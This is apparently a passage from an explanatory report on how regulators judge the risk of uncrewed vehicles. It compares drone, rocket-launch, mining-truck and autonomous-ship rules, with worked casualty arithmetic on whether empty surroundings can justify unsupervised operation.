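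At first, stopping seems to be the safest way for a haul truck to fail. The Western Australian department defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely, whether or not the machine is running. For a truck, that usually means being stationary with its brakes on. The distances involved are short. One truck that lost its grip on an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h came to rest against a bank of earth nine seconds later, so it can't have slid more than about 120 metres.

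Driverless trucks can be dangerous when they fail to stop where they should, or when they start moving again. In February 2019 a truck at Christmas Creek, a mine in Western Australia, stopped when it lost its wireless connection. According to press reports cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, it detected another truck behind it when the connection returned, stayed still for a time, and then reversed into it. On 12 November 2026 a driverless truck at the Centinela copper mine in Chile left the road and went over a drop after its communication link failed. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that nobody was hurt, and that investigators had not established whether the lost link caused the fall.

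In deep water, a ship has no equivalent of the truck's brakes. An anchor holds only where the chain can reach the bottom, and over most of the ocean it can't. A ship in difficulty needs its engine to slow down, hold its position or keep its bow to the waves. Without power, it drifts with the wind and current.

| Vehicle | Fallback states while it still has power | What happens without power | When the danger ends |
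| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | Return, hover, or land at a planned place | It falls or glides down | Soon after it lands, unless it burns |
| Haul truck | Stop in its lane and wait | The brakes stop it | When staff have isolated it, so that it cannot restart |
| Ship | Slow down, hold position, head into the waves, or anchor in shallow water | It drifts, perhaps for days | When somebody repairs it, tows it or frees it from the shore |

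This is why a fallback state for a ship, which the MASS Code also requires owners to plan, cannot simply be to switch everything off. A drone operator can choose an empty place for the drone to come down, but a ship that shuts down in an empty place may drift out of it. At 1 knot it drifts 24 nautical miles a day, and its lights and radio may fail in that time. The water has to be empty along the whole drift path, which may end on a coast with people on it.

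When a ship breaks down far from land, however, there is more time for help to arrive. Suppose that a ship without power drifts straight towards the coast at 1 knot and a tug needs 50 hours to reach it. If the engine fails 12 miles out, the ship goes aground after 12 hours, long before the tug arrives. If it fails 200 miles out, the tug has more than six days to spare. Rødseth and Wennersberg made the same comparison between the warning a system gives and the time a person needs, but here the response takes days instead of minutes. An owner could reasonably leave a ship that far out without constant monitoring. But somebody has to learn that it has broken down and send the tug, and a ship that has lost all power may be unable to call for one.

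## How small a risk counts as none

Fences, buffers and distance from the coast make harm less likely, but a barrier can fail, and a boat can turn up where nobody expected one. The claim that "no one can be endangered" can therefore mean three things, and it may be true of a ship in mid-ocean in one sense but not in another.

| What the claim may mean | What the owner has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Harm is impossible | Whatever goes wrong, the vehicle cannot hurt anybody |
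| Nobody reasonably expects harm | Someone has looked, and has good grounds to think the area is empty |
| The chance of harm is below a limit | A calculation from how often the vehicle fails, who is near and how badly it would hurt them |

### Harm that cannot happen

American launch rules come closest to testing whether harm is impossible. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches under Part 450 of the federal regulations. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the government's online edition (the eCFR) as of 13 August 2026, lists "physical containment" as one way an operator may protect the public. The operator marks out the area that the rocket's hazards could affect, shows that the rocket lacks the energy to send any hazard beyond it, and clears the area of the public. If all of that holds, no engine or steering fault can hurt a member of the public, so nobody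 has to estimate how often faults occur.

A small rocket with little fuel, launched over a closed desert range, could meet this test. An ore carrier carries fuel for thousands of miles and drifts when its engine stops, so its owner would have to clear an entire ocean to meet the test. An uncrewed boat on a fenced reservoir is about as close as a vessel could come, but the staff who launch it would still be at risk.

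A vehicle might also be too light to hurt anyone. Until 2025, SORA, EASA's method for assessing drone flights, had a separate concept of a "harmless" drone. EASA removed it because the rules for the lightest drones already covered the case. SORA still puts a single drone weighing 250 grams or less, with a top speed of at most 25 metres per second, in ground risk class 1, the lowest, wherever it flies except over crowds.

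### Harm that the pilot does not expect

In the European Commission's drone regulation, subcategory A3 covers drones of up to 25 kilograms that fly without prior permission, well away from people. The June 2020 text requires the pilot to fly where he or she "reasonably expects that no uninvolved person will be endangered". This expectation must cover the flight's whole range and duration. The drone must also stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

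A pilot can reasonably expect that a flight will endanger no one and still be wrong. If a walker steps out of a wood, the pilot has broken no rule by failing to foresee it, but must end the flight if the drone now puts the walker at risk. Pilots of some lighter drones may fly only if they do not expect to pass over uninvolved people, and the rules explicitly require them to keep any unexpected overflight as short as possible.

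A drone may not fly autonomously in an A3 area, even though the pilot expects nobody to be there. The operator has to designate a remote pilot for every flight, and the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone, except when the radio link fails or the aircraft is a free-flight model. A flight that is autonomous in the European Commission's sense has no pilot able to intervene, so it cannot meet that condition.

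Autonomous flight belongs to the "specific" category, where the European Commission lets an operator fly without a designated pilot if someone or something else performs the pilot's tasks in every phase of the flight.

A drone still needs a pilot even where the pilot expects the area to be empty, because the pilot's own observation is part of what makes that expectation reasonable. The pilot must check for uninvolved people before take-off and then keep watching the drone and the sky around it. Without the pilot, the expectation rests on a map or on a memory of what the place is usually like. A shipowner who borrowed the A3 wording would need a lookout, human or automatic, to justify the same expectation, and would have to show how well the lookout works.

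The FAA does assume the ocean is empty in one case. According to the eCFR, an operator who deliberately brings down a used rocket stage must either meet numerical limits on risk or aim at "a broad ocean area", which requires no casualty calculation.

Water that is empty enough for one falling object may be too busy for a ship, because a ship crossing it puts a much larger area at risk. Suppose the falling pieces threaten a tenth of a square mile (an invented figure) in the ocean with one small boat per 1,000 square miles. The chance that they threaten a boat is one in 10,000. An ore carrier on a 4,000-mile passage sweeps 200 square miles of the same ocean, 2,000 times as much.

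### Drones: a target of one death in a million hours

SORA uses numerical targets instead of a test based on what is expected. EASA's target is fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. The aim is for drones to pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does, a level EASA treats as socially acceptable.

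A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why it matters where a drone flies. The number of deaths per hour is the rate at which operators lose control, multiplied by the average number of deaths per loss of control:

*deaths per hour* = *losses of control per hour* × *deaths per loss of control*

Suppose a drone that crashes in a suburb kills 0.01 people on average. To stay within one death per million flight hours, its operator may lose control at most once in 10,000 hours. Over a moor with a thousandth of the suburb's population density, the average falls to 0.00001 deaths, and the operator could lose control once every 10 hours and still meet the target. The operator can therefore use a less reliable drone over emptier ground, but the target would allow unlimited crashes only if the average number of deaths per crash were exactly zero.

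In practice, operators look up a ground risk class instead of calculating expected deaths. The class depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the highest population density anywhere under the flight or its buffer. Each tenfold increase in density generally raises the class by one.

| People per square kilometre | Drone up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s |
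| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled ground, no uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

An operator may then claim a lower class, for instance because people below are indoors, the drone flies when few people are about, or it has a parachute. Measures that reduce the number of people at risk cannot bring the class below the value for controlled ground because, according to EASA, no such measure can leave fewer people at risk than controlled ground does. Operators whose final class is above 7 cannot use SORA and may need to certify the drone.

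EASA describes the row with fewer than five people per square kilometre as "remote" and gives forests, deserts and large farm parcels as examples of places "where people may be". The row above it has the lowest risk class, but to use it the operator must keep uninvolved people out. The emptier part of the ocean has roughly one ship per 4,000 square nautical miles. At 20 people per ship, that is about 0.0015 people per square kilometre, less than one three-thousandth of the "remote" row's upper limit. Yet a drone flying there would start in the same class as it would over a forest, unless its operator persuaded the authority to accept a different figure.

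SORA's next steps deal with people in the air. They sort airspace into four air risk classes, from a to d, by how often a drone would meet a crewed aircraft. In class a, the risk of collision is acceptable without any means of avoiding other aircraft, usually because the operator can expect none to be there. EASA's examples include airspace reserved for the drone, very low flight close to obstacles, and parts of northern Sweden with hardly any traffic. In the other classes, someone has to keep the drone or the sky around it in sight, or the drone must have a system for detecting and avoiding aircraft.

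This comes close to the simple rule, since an operator may leave out a safeguard when there is nobody for it to protect, but only that safeguard. SORA then combines the ground and air classes into a level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator must do to keep the flight under control. For a drone with a span of 2 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second, the levels are as follows.

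| Ground under the flight | Ground risk class | Level in class a airspace | Level in class c airspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled ground | 1 | I | IV |
| Moor, fewer than 5 people per square kilometre | 3 | II | IV |
| Suburb, fewer than 5,000 | 6 | V | V |

At levels I to III, EASA lets national authorities rely mostly on declarations about the drone's design. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, which is a formal approval of the design. In busier class c airspace, clearing people from the ground has no advantage over flying above a moor, because the people at risk are in aircraft. There must be no people anywhere the vehicle could hurt them, including in the air.

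Some safety objectives apply even at level I, when the operator has kept all uninvolved people off the ground below and nobody else uses the airspace. EASA does not allow flight without a pilot just because the area is empty.

### Rockets: limits on casualties per launch

The FAA counts casualties per launch, where a casualty is a death or a serious injury. The casualty expectation is the average number of casualties per launch, counting every possible failure. If failure *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and would cause *c<sub>i</sub>* casualties on average, then

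*E* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose a rocket has one chance in 100 of breaking up over remote ocean, which would cause 0.0005 casualties on average, and one chance in 1,000 of veering towards a coast, which would cause 0.05. Multiplying each probability by its average casualties gives 0.000005 and 0.00005, which add up to a casualty expectation of 0.000055. In a 2016 rule, the FAA required operators to combine the risk from three hazards into a single figure. In the current text, these hazards are falling debris, toxic release and distant blast.

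The limits, according to the eCFR, are:

| Who is at risk | Limit per launch |
| --- | --- |
| The public as a whole, apart from people in aircraft and neighbouring operations personnel | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Neighbouring operations personnel as a whole | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one of the neighbouring operations personnel | A 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
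| Any aircraft | A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |

The invented rocket passes the collective limit. A launch could break the collective limit by putting a tiny risk on each of a million people, or break only the individual limit by putting a substantial risk on one person. Neighbouring operations personnel, who work near the launch but are not part of it, fall between the public and the operator's own staff, and the FAA accepts a higher risk for them than for the public.

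The operator meets these limits partly by clearing people away. For ships, it has to identify the water that will contain, with 97 per cent probability, all the dangerous debris from a normal flight, such as stages that drop off as planned. It must add any water where the chance of dangerous debris hitting a vessel or landing close to it is above 1 in 100,000, where anyone on board would exceed the individual limit, or where having fewer ships would bring the collective risk down to the limit. The operator must then announce, watch, control or evacuate these areas as far as the limits require. Ships may therefore remain in an area if the collective risk is low enough.

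### When a rocket needs a means of aborting

Every guided single-use rocket used to need a flight safety system, which ends a flight that has gone wrong. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a set of slides on the new rules, explains that one is no longer required for every mission or phase of flight. Whether one is required depends on the collective risk, the individual risk and the number of casualties expected *if* a failure happens.

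Conditional expected casualties are the *c* in the formula above without the *p*. The FAA applies this measure to any failure an operator could reasonably foresee, in any significant period of flight, and counts people in places the operator does not control.

| Casualties to expect if the failure happens | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 or fewer | No means of aborting on this ground, though the other limits still apply |
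| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A flight safety system in which no credible fault adds to the risk to the public |
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable flight safety system |

An operator can avoid the requirements in the second and third rows by showing that the rocket is reliable enough in that phase, if the FAA agrees. The FAA's guidance document *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes an accepted way to do the calculation.

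The hypothetical rocket would need no abort system for a break-up over remote ocean, which would be expected to cause 0.0005 casualties. A turn towards the coast is unlikely, but it would be expected to cause 0.05 casualties, so the rocket would need a highly reliable abort system for it, even though its total expected casualties are well within the limit.

This is a graded form of the simple rule that an operator needs no means of stopping a vehicle if nobody would be hurt when it failed. Like the simple rule, and unlike the casualty expectation, it does not require the operator to know how often the rocket fails. But the FAA draws the line at one casualty per 1,000 failures instead of at zero. It uses this threshold to decide whether the rocket needs an abort system, not whether a person should operate that system.

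### Rockets that abort without a person

In older systems, safety officers on the ground tracked the rocket and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. An autonomous flight safety system does the same job on board. Before launch, people work out the limits of safe flight and load them into a computer on the rocket. During flight, the computer compares the rocket's position and speed with those limits and ends the flight if the rocket exceeds one.

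The eCFR requires a flight safety system, with or without a person involved, to abort the flight when reliable data show that the rocket has crossed a limit. The system must also abort if the rocket is approaching a state that would disable the system, or if tracking has failed and the rocket could cross a limit by flying on. The people who set the limits must allow for the delay before the system acts, the possibility that it fails, and places where blowing up the rocket would be more dangerous than letting it continue.

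A highly reliable system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. The requirement applies to the part on the rocket and, "if used", the part on the ground. An operator may therefore leave out the ground part and the person who would operate it.

To prove 99.9% reliability by repeated trials alone, an operator would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure, because a system that failed once in 1,000 trials on average would still have just under a 5% chance of passing 2,995 in a row. Operators also rely on design standards and analysis. This is possible because the system only has to compare a few measurements with limits that people chose in advance, whereas a ship's navigation system has to recognise a wooden boat in rain and decide which way to turn.

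The launch rules therefore let a rocket fly without human intervention if the operator has shown that the machine will reliably abort the flight when necessary. This applies even near a populated coast, where the need for an abort is greatest. People still decide whether to launch, and the operator must have a safety official who can examine the whole operation independently.

### Starship, January 2025

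On 16 January 2025 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on a seventh test flight. After about eight and a half minutes the company lost contact with the upper stage, which broke up and scattered debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA activated a debris response area, which it does when debris falls outside the airspace closed in advance, and controllers slowed or diverted aircraft. There were no reports of injuries and one report of minor damage to a car. SpaceX later concluded that the stage's safety system had triggered by itself after the radio link was lost, so a safety officer who relied on that link could not have helped.

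A launch operator closes enough space for a normal flight and for the likelier consequences of a failure, then shows that the remaining risk is under the limit. The debris could therefore have landed outside the closed area even if nobody miscalculated. The lack of injuries does not show that the risk was under the limit either, because a launch with a casualty expectation of 0.01, a hundred times the limit, would usually hurt nobody.

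A failure is still evidence of how often the rocket fails. An operator has to include the outcomes of all the vehicle's earlier flights when it estimates the probability of failure. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the operator bases the estimate on similar vehicles. Starship broke up again in March 2025, at a similar point in its flight. For the next flight, in May, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the airspace closed to aircraft.

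### The ore carrier against the same limits

The same calculation works for a ship. In an ocean with one small stationary boat per 1,000 square miles, an ore carrier is, on average, on a collision course with a boat 0.2 times per passage. Suppose that a collision kills or seriously injures two people and that the ship fails to avoid one boat in 1,000. Both figures are invented.

0.2 × 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0004 casualties per passage

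If it fails to avoid one boat in 10,000, the result is 0.00004. The table compares both with the launch limit and, assuming that both casualties are deaths, with the target for drones. A passage of 4,000 miles at 15 knots takes 267 hours.

| Boats the ship fails to avoid | Casualties per passage | Compared with the launch limit | Casualties per million hours | Compared with the drone target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
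| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0004 | 4 times the limit | 1.5 | 1.5 times the target |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0001 | At the limit | 0.37 | About a third of the target |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.4 times the limit | 0.15 | About a seventh of the target |

The better ship would pass both tests and the worse one would fail both, even though they sail the same ocean with the same number of people on it. The results differ because one ship avoids boats better than the other, and the simple rule was supposed to make that ability irrelevant.

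The comparison with a launch gives only a sense of scale, because a launch puts the public at risk for minutes, while a passage does so for 11 days. Launch operators can also warn ships away for an afternoon, but nobody can close a shipping route to fishing boats. The calculation for the ship leaves out its own crew, collisions with larger ships, and foundering. No authority has adopted 0.0001 casualties as the limit for a passage.

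The conditional test gives a harsher result. If the software stops avoiding obstacles at the start of an eight-hour period with the bridge empty, and nobody notices, the ship sweeps 6 square miles. The expected number of collision courses is 0.006 and, if the boats cannot move away, the expected number of casualties is 0.012. A rocket with that figure would need a highly reliable means of aborting. Keeping the ship's expected casualties below 0.001 for the whole eight hours would require fewer than one boat per 12,000 square miles.

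The ship could also pass the conditional test if the fault were detected sooner. In the ocean with one boat per 1,000 square miles, the expected number of casualties reaches 0.001 after 10 miles, or 40 minutes, so an independent alarm would be enough if it reliably brought an officer to the bridge within 40 minutes of the software failing. On a route with ten times as many boats, the officer would have four minutes.

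### Failure rates that nobody has measured

By the same arithmetic as for the rocket's safety system, showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 or lower at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. The ship averages 0.2 encounters per passage, so it would need 15,000 passages. A hundred ships making ten passages a year each would take 15 years. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 or lower would take them 150 years, and a major change to the software could mean starting again.

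Collecting enough encounters to learn from takes longer in emptier ocean, because the ship meets fewer boats. Developers can collect them faster in busy water or in simulation, but they have to argue that the results apply to meeting a small wooden boat in a mid-ocean swell.

An officer on call improves the figure if the officer's failures are independent of the software's. Yildiz and colleagues put the chance that the handover to an officer fails at nearly 5 per cent in the B ZERO design. If the handover fails one time in 20, software that misses one boat in 50 would be enough to bring the combined miss rate to one in 1,000. Without the officer, the same software would give 0.2 × 2 × 1/50 = 0.008 casualties per passage, 20 times as many as with the officer and 80 times the launch limit. These numbers assume that an alarm sounds, but none will if the radar misses the boat.

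### One ship and many

A limit per operation does not limit the total number of casualties. If a country launched 200 rockets a year, each exactly at the collective limit, the expected total would be one casualty in 50 years. If the world's autonomous ships made 50,000 ocean passages a year, the expected total would be 20 casualties a year at 0.0004 expected casualties per passage, and two a year at 0.00004. A target per hour does not limit the total either, because more ships spend more hours at sea.

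The people in the boats also meet more than one ship. A fishing boat that stays all year in an ocean region of a million square miles has a chance of about one in 5,000 of being on a collision course with any one passing ship. If the ship fails to avoid one boat in 1,000, the risk to the crew is one in 5 million, a fifth of the individual limit for a launch. After 1,000 such passages in a year, the risk is one in 5,000. Each shipowner could truthfully report a negligible risk, even though few people would call the crew's total risk negligible.

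### Ranking safeguards instead of estimating failures

Engineers at DNV, a classification society, have tried to assess autonomous ships without failure rates. EMSA commissioned them in 2020 to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which is meant to help EU countries analyse and approve designs. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a 2023 draft proposal, offered the tool to IMO for its code on autonomous ships. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind the tool. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues issued a later version in April 2025, *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*.

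The experts who worked on RBAT concluded that probabilities are unsuitable for systematic failures. These failures come from mistakes such as an incomplete specification, a programming error or poorly planned maintenance, and they are often present from the first day but hidden until particular circumstances arise. Suppose the developers never trained a ship's software on a certain type of low wooden boat. The software may miss every boat of that type and no others. A measured rate of one failure in 1,000 would then reflect how common those boats are in the test data, and it would be badly wrong on a coast where everyone fishes from them.

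Kvinnesland and colleagues instead rate each accident scenario on three ranked scales: how often the ship is exposed to the conditions that make the accident possible, how severe the worst outcome would be, and how strong the safeguards are. On the severity scale, one death is "severe" and more than one is "catastrophic", the top rank, so the collision with a two-person boat is catastrophic if both people die.

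The scale for exposure is as follows.

| Exposure | How often the event occurs | Or how long the condition lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | In one mission in 100 or fewer | Less than 1 per cent of the operating time |
| Medium | In up to one mission in ten | 1 to 10 per cent |
| High | More often than that | More than 10 per cent |
| Not relevant | The condition does not occur | |

A ship on a collision course with a boat once in five passages has high exposure. Exposure would be low only if there were no more than one boat per 20,000 square miles. The rank also depends on how the analyst counts. If each eight-hour period with an empty bridge counted as a separate mission, the figure would be 0.006 per mission and the exposure low. Exposure would also be low by duration, since a boat that is in the way for a quarter of an hour takes up a tiny part of an 11-day passage. RBAT treats navigation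 on the open ocean as a single operation, which favours counting the whole crossing, but an owner who wants a better rank could argue for one of the other methods.

Kvinnesland and colleagues count as safeguards the system's own ability to detect and correct a fault, and up to four further measures, such as an evasive manoeuvre or a remote operator who stops the ship. A measure counts only if it would work in the circumstances, would survive the original failure, and does not depend on something that has already failed. The analyst also can't count more measures than there are independent ways of detecting the problem, so an automatic turn and a call to the officer count as one if both rely on the same radar.

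In their example, a speed limit of 5 knots can reduce the harm from a collision with another ship from deaths to injuries, but a collision with a kayak may kill at any speed. The kayak may also be invisible to radar, so no collision alarm would sound. They conclude that the kayak may be the greater remaining risk, even though ships are more common and a collision with one could be worse.

An operator who continuously watches cameras and radar may notice a problem that triggers no alarm. If the operator is only on call, the strength of the safeguards may fall by one rank in many scenarios. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore suggest that constant supervision may be preferable where people have little time to detect a problem. Their method makes it possible to show that supervision matters without estimating how many boats the operator would save.

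RBAT has its own weaknesses. A safeguard qualifies if the analysts are confident that it meets the criteria, so two teams could rate the same ship differently. RBAT counts exposure per mission, so a ship gets the same rating whether its owner has one ship or a thousand. It also does not exclude probabilities entirely, since an owner with a credible argument that a failure is unlikely may use it in an alternative assessment.

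The rank "not relevant" comes closest to meaning that nobody can be hurt, and it works well for some dangers on the open sea. A ship cannot run aground in water thousands of metres deep, and its owner can confirm from a chart that the water will stay that deep. But the owner cannot use a chart to confirm that no fishing boats will be there.

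## What the rules for ships require on the open sea

The rules for ships require someone to look out for fishing boats, in mid-ocean as well as off a busy port, because charts can't show where the boats are. On a quiet sea, the rules may allow fewer people on watch, or a watch kept from shore, but none of them allows a ship to sail unsupervised on the grounds that the water around it is empty.

### Look-out, master and rescue

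Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "at all times". The crew must use sight, hearing and any other means that suits the conditions to judge the situation and the risk of collision. The rule makes no exception for empty water, and such an exception would be hard to apply, because a crew has to keep a look-out to know that the water is empty.

Rule 5 doesn't say who must keep the look-out, though. A developer can argue that cameras, microphones and radar, linked to good software, keep a look-out for the vessel. Others can argue that only people see and hear, and that the governments that agreed the rule in 1972 meant a human look-out.

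The watchkeeping standards under IMO's STCW convention, the treaty on the training and duties of seafarers, leave less room for the developer's argument. In the version published by the National Maritime Center, the American licensing office for seafarers, the look-out must give the task full attention and take on nothing that could interfere with it. The person steering doesn't count as the look-out, except on small ships with a clear view all round. The look-out must also detect ships and aircraft in distress, shipwrecked people, wrecks and debris, so the job includes watching for people the ship might rescue as well as those it might hit.

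The only relaxation the standards allow in quiet seas is that the officer of the watch may be the sole look-out in daylight. An early IMO resolution allowed this only after the officer had assessed the situation on each occasion and established "without doubt" that it was safe, taking account of the weather, visibility, traffic density, nearby hazards and any traffic lanes. The current standards add that the officer must be able to call help to the bridge at once. These factors closely resemble the B ZERO project's limits for an empty bridge, but an officer who satisfies them may only send the second look-out away and must stay on the bridge.

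Article 94 of the United Nations law of the sea convention also requires each state to ensure that every ship flying its flag is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. Under Article 98, the state must require the master to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, and to go to the rescue of people in distress, as far as that is reasonable and does not seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers.

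The duty to rescue applies even when the ship endangers nobody. An ore carrier is no threat to a castaway 30 miles off its route, but a master who learns of the castaway may still have to turn towards them. The exception for danger to crew and passengers cannot apply to a ship without people, so a master ashore has fewer grounds for refusing than a master on board.

### Trials with one officer on the bridge at night

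Shipowners have long wanted to let one officer keep the night watch alone, a much smaller relaxation than an empty bridge. In darkness, the officer of the watch must have a second person as look-out. From 1991, a circular from IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, MSC/Circ.566, let ship operators run trials without the second person. About thirty ships took part at first. The results indicated "at least the same degree of safety and pollution prevention" as the ordinary arrangement, according to a press release by Groke Technologies, a Finnish maker of look-out equipment, published in the American transport journal AJOT.

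Thirty ships are too few to support that conclusion. EMSA's recent average is 131 accidents and near-accidents a year per 1,000 EU-registered ships. At that rate, thirty ships would have about four a year, and night collisions would be a small part of these. The trials might have revealed a disastrous arrangement, but they probably would not have revealed one that doubled the risk of collision.

Several governments objected, and IMO dropped the trials. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues* reports that IMO then revived them until the end of 1997, after which it was to evaluate the results and reconsider whether to change the STCW convention. Groke dates the call to stop the trials to a June 1996 circular, MSC/Circ.733. Both accounts can be right if that circular let the last trials run to a fixed date. In 1998 the committee considered the results and kept the requirement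 for a second look-out. Its circular from that year, MSC/Circ.867, is one of the three that shipowners now want IMO to withdraw.

After a container ship was lost in British waters with its cargo, spilling oil, the MCA, the agency behind the British notices on small autonomous craft, reminded ships of the look-out duty. It strongly advised them not to sail with a lone look-out in darkness, but crews still do. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports 81 completed investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since June 2009, when the alarm that checks whether the officer is alert first became compulsory. In 20 of them, the officer had been alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, or somebody had disabled the alarm, or both. Nobody knows how many voyages involved these practices without an accident, so the figure doesn't measure how much more dangerous they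 are.

The Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, have asked IMO to withdraw the circulars so that trials can resume. Liberia separately supported one-officer bridges at night. A paper submitted in March 2023 argued that new equipment may detect things better than people can. Groke, which sells such equipment, backed the request in August 2024. Another reason, according to Niels van de Minkelis of the Dutch shipowners' association, is that a seafarer who does not stand watch at night is available for work by day.

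The Maritime Safety Committee told its sub-committee on training and watchkeeping to treat the request as a priority at the sub-committee's February 2025 session. At that session the sub-committee finished identifying gaps in the STCW convention, the first phase of a review of the whole convention, according to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025). By the time the sub-committee next met, in February 2026, the committee had told it to organise the revision of the text and had endorsed a faster schedule, according to IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). It is unclear whether the trials may now resume. A permanent change to the night look-out would need an amendment to the standards under revision.

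### Which vessels the MASS Code covers

IMO wrote the MASS Code to supplement these duties and invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions describe what owners and authorities "should" do, and it can't release a ship from a binding treaty such as SOLAS, IMO's main convention on safety at sea.

The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, broadly those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, where the flag state's authority finds other rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries, and other ships that a government owns or operates only for non-commercial purposes.

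These exclusions cover many of the vessels that already sail without a crew. The Code does not apply to the US Navy's test boats off California or the boat that rescued two soldiers off Oman. NOAA's research craft on Lake Erie was both too small for the Code and a government vessel. But the collision regulations apply to every vessel on the high seas, including warships.

The Code applies to individual functions of a ship, so a ship with a full crew can fall under it even when people on board handle all the others. The technology must support or replace the crew in conducting or controlling some function, and more automation alone is not enough. The ore carrier in the Polaris study, with its crew on board and nobody on the bridge, would probably qualify.

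### As safe as a conventional ship, on the same ocean

An owner must show the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The owner and the flag state's authority agree on the criteria and how to assess them. IMO gives no figure comparable to the FAA's limit on casualties per launch.

Using a conventional ship as the benchmark weakens the case for relying on empty water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software fails to avoid one boat in 1,000, an officer fails to avoid one in 5,000, and each collision kills or seriously injures two people. The expected casualties on a 4,000-mile passage by the ore carrier from the earlier examples are as follows.

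| Boats on the ocean | With the software | With the officer | Software compared with officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 1,000 square miles | 0.0004 | 0.00008 | 5 times worse |
| One per 10,000 square miles | 0.00004 | 0.000008 | 5 times worse |

On the emptier ocean, the software would meet a limit of 0.0001 casualties per passage, the FAA's figure for a launch, but would still be five times worse than the officer. An emptier sea makes autonomous and conventional ships safer by the same factor, so it gives an owner no advantage unless the authority compares an autonomous ship in mid-ocean with conventional ships everywhere, rather than on the same route. The advantage would then be large. IMO does not specify which comparison it means.

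IMO also states that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so a fishing crew does not have to keep out of its way just because nobody is on its bridge.

### What may depend on place and traffic

The Code deals with place and traffic in the operational envelope, which should describe the geographic area in which the ship may operate, the communications coverage and traffic conditions there, and limits on weather. It should also set out the limits on each way of operating the ship during a single voyage. An owner could therefore seek approval for a system that navigates by itself only in deep water, in moderate seas and below a stated density of traffic. B ZERO's list of limits would fit into such a document almost unchanged.

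A ship should be able to detect whether its systems are still within the conditions they were designed for, and an alert should sound when a critical system exceeds those conditions or is about to. Alerting before the limit is reached addresses the problem Rødseth and Wennersberg raised, that an alarm at the limit comes too late, but IMO does not say how far ahead the alert should come.

An autonomous system can only assess the traffic it detects. From 1 January 2028, IMO (2026) expects ships to be able to use a successor to AIS that authenticates its messages. This should make it harder to broadcast false positions, but it will not reveal a wooden boat that broadcasts nothing.

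The owner may also change how the ship operates from one phase of the voyage to the next, if the approved plan contains the criteria for the change. The flag state's authority, or a body it recognises, issues a record with the ship's certificate. Its "Supervision & Location" column has an entry for each function in each mode and phase. The entry for navigation might be "officer, bridge" near the coast and "remote operator, control centre" in mid-ocean.

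IMO defines an agent, which may perform or supervise control actions, as "a human or software". For the system that monitors a ship's stability, IMO expressly allows either an independent function or a human operator to provide continuous supervision. The chapter on navigation has no such alternative. Under that chapter, the software should keep track of the surroundings and the ship's progress, alert the master if the ship needs to leave its planned route, and yield control when a person overrides it.

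An owner may also need fewer safeguards in empty water, because IMO calls for several independent safeguards in proportion to the risk. It lets communications link requirements differ between phases of the voyage. A fallback state should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Slowing down and waiting could achieve that in deep, quiet water but would be a poor choice in a traffic lane. During the tests before approval, the authority specifies where the ship may operate. Simulation may supplement those tests but not replace full-scale trials.

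### Who must be ready to take over

The rules on people are the same in every area. Everyone who manages an autonomous ship, on board or ashore, should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without putting the task at risk. A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode and have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. The master should have access to alerts at all times and should approve the voyage plan and any change to it.

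Michael Kei writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that the industry's focus is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised, autonomous and remotely supported ones, which still rely on people on board or ashore. Kei is a vice president at ABS, the classification society in the Polaris study.

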